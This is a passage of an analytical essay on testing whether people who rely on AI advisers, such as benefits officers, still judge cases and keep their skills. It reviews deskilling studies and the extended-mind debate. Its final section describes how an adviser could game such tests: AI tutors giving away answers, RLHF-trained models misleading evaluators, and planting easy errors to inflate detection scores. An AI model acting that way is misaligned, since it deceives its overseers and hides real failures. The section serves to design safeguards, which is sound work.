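The results may differ so much because the AI took over the part of the work that the later test measured in some cases but not in others. The Turkish students let a chatbot solve problems and were then tested on solving problems themselves. The American undergraduates let AI do some of the writing, so they spent 12 percent less time on it and 10 percent more time reading and searching, which helps on a knowledge test. Among those who had AI draft their essays, the improvement in essay quality was gone a week later. The explanation also fits the earlier chess experiment, in which naming the move hurt later play but pointing out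 the critical moment didn't. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, but it suggests that a benefits adviser should fetch documents and check dates before it offers to weigh the evidence.

### Evidence from people at work

Short experiments can't show what years of reliance do to an expert. Studies of ordinary work come closer, but it is hard to tell from them whether reliance caused any change in the expert.

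The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most cited study, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, when they worked without the system, they found at least one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

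Lenharo presents this as showing how quickly AI can erode skill. That may be true, but the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the system. The patients may have differed between the periods. If clinics tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, for instance, the detection rate without it would have dropped even if the doctors were as good as ever. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

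*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that removed the AI after a period of use. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
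| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last columns for either group. This only weakly contradicts the Polish result. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. A retrospective study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that those who trained with AI did better in their later independent work.

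The best evidence that workers can learn from an adviser comes from customer service. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 support agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. They resolved 15 percent more issues an hour, and agents who had used the system kept some of that gain when it went down. Few workplaces get anything as close to a removal test as these outages. But the study covered one firm, and support agents get much faster feedback than benefits officers do.

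Schools and contests produce plenty of data, but it can mislead in other ways. Students often do much better on coursework with AI than in exams without it, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that exams also differ in format, timing and stakes. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among programmers who reached a major university contest, those whose records shifted more towards this pattern did better without AI. Yao attributes this to the contest having already filtered out people who let AI practise for them. An agency would see a similar pattern if it tested only officers who had already passed an exam without the adviser.

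### Can people tell what they have lost?

The Turkish students' results suggest that asking officers how well they could manage alone won't work, though it would be much easier than testing them without the adviser. Students with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had worked with AI rated their success in an unaided round higher than people who hadn't, although they did not do reliably better. Among the 97 people with ordinary AI help, those who had done better with it tended to do worse alone.

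Feeling competent doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of learning either. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing exercises, how competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) explains that people who practise with support judge their understanding by how well the practice went, and suggests giving learners feedback on their own use of AI. A supervisor who judges somebody else by their supported practice can make the same mistake. When Wu and colleagues used people's results during the middle round to predict their later unaided speed, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

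*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes studies in which people answered logic questions with AI and overestimated their scores by about 4 points. This related finding is sometimes quoted as evidence of what happens when the adviser is taken away, but the people were misjudging their assisted work.

People can sometimes judge accurately how much an adviser helps them. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students who had used AI gave estimates close to the true average effect, while those who hadn't used it overestimated the effect. The agency could ask officers to predict their unaided score just before the test, then show them their predicted and actual scores.

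### How reliance can feed on itself

A loss of a few points would matter less if it stopped there. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a model in which it may not. The model follows a person's skill at working alone, *s*, and the share of tasks she hands to the AI, *p*. Both run from 0 to 1, and they change at these rates:

change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *D·p·s*]

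change in *p* = *K·p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

Here *a* is the AI's skill, *D* is how fast unused skill fades, and *K* is how quickly she adjusts her reliance. The first square bracket represents the skill she gains from tasks she does herself and loses through those she hands over. The second compares her errors with the AI's, and if hers are larger, she hands over more tasks.

If she always delegated the same share *p* of her work, her skill would settle at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *D·p*). With *D* at 2, delegating half her tasks would leave her with a skill of one-third. But when her reliance responds to results, she drifts towards either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation.

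With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (*D* = 2 and *K* = 3), an officer who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates a tenth of her claims overtakes an AI with a skill of 0.5 before her reliance has grown much, and from then on she delegates less and less. If the AI's skill is 0.9, her own rises to a little over 0.5 while she delegates more and more. Once she delegates about 30 percent of her claims, she no longer practises enough to keep what she has learned, and her skill starts to fall towards zero. A study that ended at the peak would show that she had improved. In this model, an adviser that makes fewer mistakes is more likely to cause this loss of skill.

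Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to real people, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. In the basic version, nobody learns from delegated work, although the support agents seem to have learned from it. When Huang and Vishnoi add such learning, the lower extreme rises above zero but remains. They also prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with access to it than she would have without. To prove this, they assume that anyone who practises alone long enough becomes perfect. If an AI is better than any human will ever be, someone could delegate everything, lose the skill and still get permanently better results.

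Timing matters in practice because, in the model, a beginner can become dependent at a much lower level of delegation than an expert. New officers could decide their first few hundred claims alone, on archived files, before they start using the adviser.

### If the tool is always there

Hanna might reply that she has no reason to keep a skill she will never use without the adviser, since it is on her desk every day. Trattner accepts this for some tools, since a calculator can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic.

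The reply works well for adding up a claimant's weekly payments. The software practically never gets the sum wrong, nothing else in Hanna's job depends on her doing it by hand, and claimants have no right to have an officer do the arithmetic. The reply also works for many people who face a decision only once, such as the warehouse worker, who doesn't need to become good at choosing between back operations.

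Reading medical evidence is different, partly because the adviser may not always be there. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for over ten years. By the time their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Suppliers also raise prices, change models and have outages. Even if the adviser stays, an officer needs some of the skill to notice when it is wrong, and the ability to notice errors seems to have suffered most among Shen and Tamkin's developers. Other skills matter because later learning depends on them. Liu and colleagues defend testing people on fractions, which any calculator can handle, because someone who never masters fractions will struggle to learn algebra.

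The argument about catching errors gets weaker as advisers improve, and it may already be out of date for some kinds of claim. The argument from the claimant's entitlement doesn't weaken in the same way. If the agency owes each claimant an officer's assessment, it needs officers who can make one, however good the software is. It then has to accept the burden of keeping them in practice, for example by having each officer, on one day each month, decide claims before seeing the adviser's view.

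Hanna could still reply, more boldly, that a tool she can always reach is part of her own mind, so testing her without it is like testing her with half her memory missing.

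## When the adviser may count as part of the principal's mind

Hanna says the adviser is part of her own mind. Two philosophers have defended the idea behind this, though it sounds like an excuse. Every test so far depends on a boundary between principal and adviser. If she is right, the boundary they depend on is in the wrong place, and she made her own judgment, partly in software, when she refused the warehouse worker's claim.

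### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in his head in about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant turned shapes as fast as the computer does, we would count its work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside his skull. Their rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that a process we would call thinking if it happened in the head is part of the person's thinking wherever it happens.

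Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

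Four features make the notebook a good candidate for part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he wrote the information there because he had consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers think the first three are crucial. They are less sure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

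If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, taking it away is like removing part of his brain. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. By confiscating the notebook, an examiner could learn how much Otto remembers without it, but that would be a cruel and misleading way to test whether he can get to a museum.

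### Does an AI adviser qualify?

Hanna and Officer A both use the agency's adviser on every claim.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Adviser, as Hanna uses it | Adviser, as Officer A uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Yes | No, she rereads the evidence when they disagree |
| Past endorsement | Yes | No, each recommendation is new | No |

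Hanna meets the three conditions that Clark and Chalmers consider crucial. She could add that she endorsed the adviser as a whole after checking its record. But Otto endorsed the address itself, while Hanna had never heard of the warehouse worker when she decided to trust the adviser. If a general endorsement were enough, she would already have beliefs about thousands of claimants whose files nobody has opened, because she would accept whatever the adviser recommended. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat.

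Her better argument is that the adviser is part of her reasoning, like the Tetris button, rather than a store of her beliefs. A Tetris player doesn't need to have endorsed a rotated shape in advance. She can also point out that her own ability to read medical evidence makes no difference. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider an Inga who remembers the address but uses a notebook anyway, and they see no reason why her memory should stop the notebook from counting as part of her mind.

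### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think this line of argument commits what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to assume that if two things are closely connected, one must be part of the other. The nerves that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle, and a rock would not become part of your memory if you carried it everywhere and trusted it completely. To show that a notebook is part of a mind, we would first need to know what makes a process mental. Adams and Aizawa propose that mental processes must involve meanings that don't depend on convention. Ink and stop signs fail this condition because they mean something only by social agreement.

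An AI adviser is a harder case than a notebook because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside such a system has meaning of its own. Even if something did, that might not do much to make the adviser part of Hanna's mind. A system that really thought would seem more like a second thinker than a part of her, and agreeing with another thinker doesn't usually make that thinker's thoughts hers. Clark and Chalmers do allow exceptions, such as a couple who depend on each other as Otto depends on his notebook.

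The charge of a fallacy seems too strong. Clark and Chalmers argue from how the notebook's entries guide Otto's actions, and a rock doesn't guide actions in that way. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think it raises a good question about when a person and a tool count as one thinker. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means and claims.

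The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger suggests in *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, that whether something is part of human cognition could depend on what happens when it is removed. Given the objection, a drop in performance alone can't settle this. A surgeon does worse without an anaesthetist, and nobody thinks the anaesthetist is part of the surgeon's mind.

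### Taking responsibility for a tool

Virtue epistemologists, who treat knowledge as something a person achieves through her own abilities, also require responsibility. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man called Truetemp who doesn't know that a surgeon has put a thermometer in his head. It gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he accepts them without wondering where they come from. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though the device is inside his skull and he automatically trusts the beliefs it gives him. In 2010 Duncan Pritchard argued that a tool can add to a person's abilities only if she has properly integrated it into the way she forms beliefs, which normally requires some grasp of why it is reliable.

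Hanna does better than Truetemp, because she knows where the recommendations come from and checked the adviser's record once before relying on it. Orestis Palermos has argued that a person needn't check every result, as long as she would notice and respond if something went wrong. But Hanna wouldn't notice, because she doesn't open the files.

### Trusting a tool and catching its mistakes

Automatic endorsement supports Hanna's claim that the adviser is part of her mind, but it also makes people miss planted errors. So an officer who gets better at catching the adviser's mistakes has a weaker case for calling it part of herself. In later wording that Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark writes that for information to count as part of a person's mind, the person should not usually subject it to critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people". The adviser's recommendations are much closer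 to those opinions than to memories, so this condition also counts against Hanna's claim.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that people who use a language model well are consulting it rather than extending their minds with it. They prefer the looser idea of "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 and which doesn't require users to endorse the AI's output automatically.

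Clark is more hopeful. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that generative AI can in principle become part of a person's thinking, and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of choosing carefully which mental work they let AI take over. *Doom Researching* gives the example of a researcher who keeps the judgment for herself when she asks AI to find a reference, but hands it over when she asks which questions matter and what to conclude. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues divide the skills involved into monitoring, such as noticing that your confidence has risen without new evidence, and control, such as deciding to stop and check.

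This advice seems to conflict with Clark's own condition that a person accept what a tool offers automatically, but a person could meet both by trusting the tool by default and stopping to scrutinise it when something doesn't fit. Inga trusts her memory and Otto trusts his notebook, but she would stop and think if she suddenly remembered that the museum was in Paris, and so would he if he found that address written down. A benefits officer could likewise use the figures from a tool that looks up payment rates without checking them, but stop if one was ten times the usual amount.

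That works for a payment rate because a bad one often looks wrong, but a mistaken recommendation to refuse looks like any other. To notice the mistake, the officer has to assess the evidence herself, and by then she is treating the recommendation as advice. So the conflict remains for tools that supply verdicts, though it mostly disappears for tools that supply facts.

### A notebook that someone else can rewrite

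The adviser forms new judgments, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. Generative AI can also help shape what a person wants to do, and *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) treats this influence as a difference from ordinary mental extension.

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Software updates make the question practical. Suppose the supplier installs a new version on Monday night that is stricter about back pain. If the adviser is part of Hanna's mind, she would have changed her mind overnight without learning or reconsidering anything, and on Tuesday she would refuse a man she would have approved on Monday. It is simpler to say that the supplier changed its product.

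Other researchers think AI can be part of the mind and find that alarming. In *System 0*, Chiriatti, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues (2025) describe AI as a layer that comes before both fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), because it selects and arranges the information people think about. They argue that AI systems meet several criteria for integration, including reliability, trust and adaptation to the individual. These criteria come from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who treats integration as a matter of degree. By his criteria, the agency's adviser is only weakly integrated with Hanna, because it gives every officer the same recommendation and information flows only one way, whereas Otto both reads his notebook and writes in it.

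*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) calls the danger "cognitive colonization". A notebook serves its owner's purposes, but an AI system also serves its developer's, such as keeping people engaged. Once someone takes the system's results for her own thoughts, she can't see or refuse this influence. Shaw and Nave, who ran the puzzle experiment with faulty chatbot answers, describe people as surrendering to AI. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues reply that nobody surrenders to a part of herself. They would instead ask whether a person would endorse the system's results on reflection.

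Their evidence includes a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI system and kept making its mistakes after they lost access to it. A bias that remains when the software is gone must be in the person's own head, and students pick up bad habits from human teachers too, so the experiment doesn't show that the system had been part of the participants' minds. But the result matters for anyone who tests people without their adviser. Ines's unaided decisions, for example, would not show how she judged before the adviser influenced her.

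Hanna also assumes that she is at the centre and the adviser is an addition to her. Smart, Clowes and Clark built a chatbot that answers questions in Clark's style, using passages from 58 of his publications. The language model seems to play the role of Otto's brain, and the database that of his notebook, but a separate app receives each question, fetches the passages, sends them to the model and displays the answer. Smart and colleagues therefore ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended system, rather than the model as part of the app's. They disagree among themselves about how much this matters.

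Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go somewhere, whereas at the agency the software opens the claim, produces a recommendation and prompts Hanna to click. If anything has been extended here, it may be the agency's software, with Hanna as one of its parts. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* discusses this reversed arrangement under the name "human-extended machine cognition".

### The person or the person with the tool

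An assessor has to state, before she tests anyone, whether she is judging the person or the person with the tool, but she doesn't have to settle where minds end. Driving examiners let people wear glasses during the test, and the licence can then require glasses at the wheel. An optician checking the same person's unaided eyesight takes the glasses off. Even Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people always carry with them are worth studying in their own right.

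For a benefits decision, the assessor should judge the officer alone, because the claimant is owed an officer's assessment. Counting the adviser as part of the officer would defeat the purpose of that right. If the same software were part of twenty officers' minds, a claimant who asked for a second officer to review the case would be assessed largely by the same mind.

An assessor who wants to judge the officer alone should remove whatever weighs the evidence for her but leave whatever only delivers it. A blind officer, for example, may have software that reads the file aloud. The software meets the conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, and removing it would test her eyesight instead of her judgment. One system can do both. A minister's AI assistant works like Otto's notebook when it reminds her of a promise she recorded last year, but it is an adviser when it recommends breaking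 the promise.

Judging the person with the tool makes more sense for someone like the programmer who always works with a coding assistant. The assessor should still ask for evidence:

- The tool is there whenever the person makes this kind of decision. Usage logs, records of outages and the supplier's contract can show this.
- The pair does better than the tool alone. Officer A meets this condition, but Officer B makes the adviser's results worse.
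- The person notices when the tool fails, at least where she has the information and skill to do so.
- She knows who can change the tool and what it is designed to achieve, and would still choose to use it.
- Nobody is entitled to her judgment without it.

The result then applies only to that person with that version of the tool, so the assessor should repeat the test after a major update.

Someone may still object to any test that takes the tool away. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system people reason with requires justification in proportion to what they lose, even if the system only supports their thinking and isn't part of it. It adds that users can often provide evidence no one else can about whether they are extending their thinking or have become dependent. The demand for justification is reasonable, and an agency can meet it by warning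 officers, using archived claims and keeping the test short. Users' accounts are worth considering too, but they can't replace the test, because people often misjudge how well they would manage alone.

Hanna can show that the adviser is always there, but not that she adds anything to it or would notice if it failed. The warehouse worker was entitled to an officer's judgment, so the assessor should test Hanna without the adviser.

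## Putting the tests together when they disagree

Hanna could do very well on a test without the adviser and still fail a test of whether she judged the warehouse worker's claim herself. Both results would be correct, because the first test measures her competence and the second checks who made a decision. An assessor should therefore report both results and not average them. Trattner likewise warns against reducing such results to a single certification score.

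Raees and Papangelis found that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance, so there is no standard way to combine the tests. The approach below is a proposal based on what each test measures, except where a source is named.

### Which tests suit which decision

The warehouse worker will probably choose between a back operation and physiotherapy only once, so it makes little sense to test how well he would choose next time. Trattner thinks later unaided performance matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, can learn strategies for the task, are likely to face similar cases without the tool, and could make serious mistakes. A benefits officer meets all of these conditions, but the worker meets only the last. An assessor should record his values before he gets the advice, then ask him to explain his choice and say what would have changed it. The assessor should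 not plant an error in advice about a real operation. With only one decision, the assessor has to judge from a few answers and can't be very sure of the verdict.

Tests that plant errors or change facts also need a right answer that the tester can check. Raees and Papangelis point out that most measures of reliance assume there is one, although the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer. If a minister asks whether to cut a benefit, a tester can plant a wrong cost figure in the advice but can't plant a wrong recommendation, because the question has no fixed right answer. The minister's explanation of her decision and her treatment of the options she rejected then matter more. If the choice depends mainly on values, it also matters more whether her decision fits what she said she cared about before she got the advice.

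When the principal is an organisation, the assessor has to decide whose judgment counts. The ICO's test of meaningful human involvement seems to require only one person who can really change the decision, so the assessor doesn't need to test every clerk who handled the file. But one officer's diligence doesn't show that the rest of the agency is diligent. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently, so an assessor should sample decisions from several offices and kinds of claim.

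A board is harder to assess because three directors can vote for the same merger for different reasons, so the board may have no single rationale to explain. The assessor can interview the directors separately to find out whether anyone who influenced the decision had assessed the merger themselves. If all three just followed the AI adviser's paper, nobody on the board judged the merger.

### What to do first, and what to settle beforehand

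The cheapest checks should come first.

| Step | Rough cost | Described under |
|---|---|---|
| Read a batch of the adviser's reports | An afternoon | A checklist for a piece of counsel |
| Calculate how often each officer agrees and switches | Very little, if the software records first answers | Measuring how far advice moves a choice |
| Question officers about recent decisions | Ten minutes or more per claim | Four questions for the officer; A procedure for finding the missing options |
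| Reverse recommendations and change facts in archived claims | Several weeks | Running the test on old files |
| Plant realistic errors | Three weeks for an office of 20, over a year for one officer | Planting the errors |
| Take the adviser away | Weeks or months | Taking the adviser away |

An assessor can stop when no remaining result would change what the agency does. If an officer can't explain any of her refusals, the agency should act on that before spending a year on tests with planted errors. It could also reserve the expensive tests for the decisions that matter most. The British rules in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) cover only decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone, which is a reasonable threshold for those tests.

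Regulators have used agreement as a first filter for years. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Agreement rates are easy to measure, and this is a sensible use of them, but a low rate shouldn't clear anyone, because Officer C, who rejects advice more or less at random, has the lowest rate of the three officers. The agency should therefore put a few randomly chosen officers through the later tests, whatever their agreement rates.

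The assessor should write down the comparison group, the threshold and the unit before seeing any results, because all three are easy to adjust afterwards to suit a preferred verdict. A good comparison group is colleagues who decide the same files without a recommendation. The threshold should also come from these colleagues rather than from published experiments, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The unit might be one officer's decisions on one kind of claim with one version of the adviser.

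Trattner would also set in advance the delay before the unaided test and the smallest difference that matters. Comparing each of two versions of a tool with each of two comparison groups already gives four results, so the assessor should say beforehand which one counts most. The possible verdicts must include "unresolved".

### Two verdicts on Officer A

Officer A accepts most of the adviser's right recommendations and rejects 9 of 20 wrong ones. Suppose the agency now interviews her about 20 recent decisions. It also gives her 20 archived claims, changing one decisive fact in each but keeping the original recommendation. Finally, it has her decide 200 claims without the adviser. All the results below are invented.

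| Test | Officer A | Plausible range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate explanations | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | None |
| Correct answers on changed claims | 9 of 20 | 26% to 66% | 18 of 20 for colleagues who saw no recommendation |
| Unaided accuracy on claims of matched difficulty | 68% | 61% to 74% | 73% before the adviser came; 74% for colleagues who never used it |

The agency had set a threshold of 16 out of 20 for the changed claims.

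Her explanations and her answers on the changed claims seem to conflict, but they may fit together better than they appear to. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that officers adequately explain 90 percent of the claims they judged and 40 percent of those on which they deferred. If Officer A judged a share *m* of her claims herself, then

0.9*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*) = 0.8

which makes *m* 0.8. With only 20 interviews, it could plausibly be anything from about 0.4 to 1.

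The changed claims give a second estimate of *m*. If officers who judge these claims get 90 percent right, as her colleagues did, and officers who defer get none right, *m* is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.7. Both results therefore fit an officer who judges between 40 and 70 percent of such claims for herself.

Officer A makes many of her own decisions, but the adviser settles a large share of them. The agency can be very confident that she doesn't simply follow the adviser's recommendations, because an officer who followed them nine times out of ten would get nine or more of the changed claims right less than once in 10,000 attempts. It can also be fairly confident that she falls short of the 80 percent threshold, because even the top of her range is well below it. The agency still can't tell any particular claimant whether the officer or the adviser decided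 his claim.

The agency should next look at her first answers on the 11 changed claims she got wrong. If she answered correctly before seeing the recommendation and then switched, the advice replaced a sound judgment, and the agency could ask her to write down a reason whenever she switches. If she never noticed the changed fact, she may be skimming files because she expects a recommendation, or she may not know the rule.

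The conclusion about competence is much less certain. Officer A scored five points lower than before the adviser came. If she decided 200 claims each time, the true change could plausibly be anything from a 14-point fall to a 4-point rise. If the agency had decided in advance to ignore changes smaller than five points, it could not tell whether she had a loss that matters. It would need about 1,300 unaided decisions from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true five-point fall, and it can no longer collect the earlier ones. An agency about to introduce an adviser should therefore test its officers without it first, and plan to pool their results.

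The colleagues' 74 percent doesn't help much without their earlier score. If they used to score 70, they improved while she declined, which would suggest that the adviser caused her decline. If they used to score 79, they declined by as much as she did, perhaps because the rules had become more complicated. They may also differ from her in other ways, such as working in an office that handles simpler claims.

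The agency should record her competence as unresolved, with weak evidence of a small loss. That evidence justifies some unaided practice and another test in six months, but not telling her that the adviser has damaged her skills.

### How to read common conflicts

| Person | Results that seem to conflict | Who decides | Competence | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert who usually agrees | Matches nearly every recommendation, but responds to changed facts | The expert | High | Whether she still reads the files when she agrees |
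| Fluent explainer who misses errors | Explains decisions well, but accepts wrong recommendations | Often the adviser | Good at arguing, doubtful at checking | Whether colleagues without advice get the same cases right |
| Deliberate delegator | Understands little about the case, but checks the adviser's record | The adviser, under a policy the delegator chose | Unknown | Whether she stops delegating when the record gets worse |
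| Learner | Follows closely now, but needs less help later | Mostly the adviser at first | Rising | How she does alone, compared with learners who had no adviser |
| Dependent user whose values are well served | Choices fit her values, but she manages badly alone | Often the adviser | Low | What she would do if the service changed or closed |

These readings are reasoned from the tests, but research bears on several of them.

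When an expert agrees with advice more and more often, the reason is worth checking. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied support agents whose software suggested replies. The rate at which the top agents followed the suggestions rose as quickly as it did among weaker agents, even though the software slightly lowered the quality of the top agents' conversations. The researchers suggest that top agents may see little point in writing a better reply when an adequate one is already on the screen.

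The same study also has evidence on whether agents learned from the software. During outages, agents who had used it finished chats about 15 to 25 percent faster than before it arrived. The gain was small if the outage came a month after they started using the software, and larger if it came after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who often ignored them. Perhaps people have to try a suggestion to see how customers respond to it. But outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether agents solved the customer's problem. Faster work may not reflect better judgment, since a benefits officer who decides claims faster without the adviser may just be reading less of each claim.

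Evidence on the fluent explainer is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations on one task often agreed with its correct predictions but were the least likely to correct its wrong ones, though chance could explain the differences. On another task, people who saw explanations had the highest rates of both. An assessor therefore can't use an officer's fluency, which she may have picked up from the adviser, to judge how well she catches the adviser's errors.

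The deliberate delegator can take a version of the changed-facts test that changes the adviser's record. As an exercise, the agency could show Hanna a month in which tribunals had overturned a third of the adviser's refusals. If she starts opening files, she is supervising the adviser, even though she isn't judging the claims. If she carries on as before, her checks on its record aren't guiding her decisions either.

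Dependence can be far more serious than an officer's reliance on software. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, sometimes over hundreds of exchanges, about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. Message limits distressed some of them. In about a quarter of the patterns they identified, the users had no working support from other people. Even if the advice serves such a person's values well, an assessor shouldn't take it away just to measure how badly she copes. Sharma and colleagues argue that in a crisis a person's immediate safety matters more than her empowerment. For someone who is coping well and has chosen to rely on an assistant in private matters, dependence may be acceptable if she has somewhere else to turn.

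### How an adviser could game the tests

An adviser could make principals pass the tests without improving their judgment, even if nobody intends it. For example, if an agency pays its supplier according to officers' results, the supplier may keep whichever version of the adviser produces the best scores.

Research on AI tutors shows how this can happen. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a method that rewards a tutor if a simulated student can solve the problem after talking with it, and separately rewards good teaching. Its designers expected that a tutor rewarded only for the student's success would often give away the answer.

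Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to design a test on which being given the answer wouldn't help the student. The student, a small language model, had to solve a new version of the problem. It could see its own messages from the lesson but not the tutor's. Even so, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of dialogues. The figure fell to 31 percent when the researchers also penalised the tutor for giving away solutions or making false statements. The student improved almost equally in both cases, by about a quarter of the gap between its original score and a perfect one, so its test results couldn't show whether the tutor had taught it or just told it the answer.

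As a side effect of the training, the tutor asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often but stopped setting independent work altogether. Independent work helps over several problems, and the training rewarded results on only one. An adviser trained on the results of officers' interviews could similarly drill them in convincing rationales and never have them work through a file alone. Macina and colleagues compared the versions with and without penalties in single training runs of their smallest model, and a simulated student may not learn as people do. But the risk of optimising for people's reactions also exists outside simulations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training models for human approval made them more convincing to human evaluators but hardly more accurate.

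An adviser could also leave easy errors for officers to catch. Officer A rejects 9 of 20 realistic errors. If the adviser also made 20 obvious errors, such as listing a claimant's age as 400, she would probably reject all of those. Her rejection rate would rise from 45 to 72.5 percent, and her discrimination score (*d′*) from 0.9 to 1.6. The 11 serious errors would still get through, and she might trust the adviser more because she had caught so many errors.

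The agency can make gaming harder, but each safeguard has a cost.

- It can write the tests itself, keep them from the supplier and replace them regularly. This takes up senior officers' time, and it makes results from different years harder to compare.
- It can have colleagues decide the test claims without advice, then report easy and hard errors separately. This takes those colleagues away from real claims and leaves fewer errors in each group, so the results are less precise.
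- It can keep test results out of the supplier's contract and training data. The supplier then has less reason to help officers learn, and less information about how to do it.
- It can test officers alone after a delay, on kinds of claim the adviser hasn't drilled them on. This is slow, and the adviser may have changed by the time the results arrive.
- It can inspect the adviser's conversations for answers given away too early. Human readers are expensive, and AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred those with more potential to disempower the user. Macina and colleagues used one AI judge in training and a different one for the final evaluation, which at least prevents a tutor from succeeding only by exploiting the first judge's quirks.

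Secret tests also make it harder for officers to challenge an unfair result. The agency can reduce that problem by publishing each set of test claims and answers once it stops using them.
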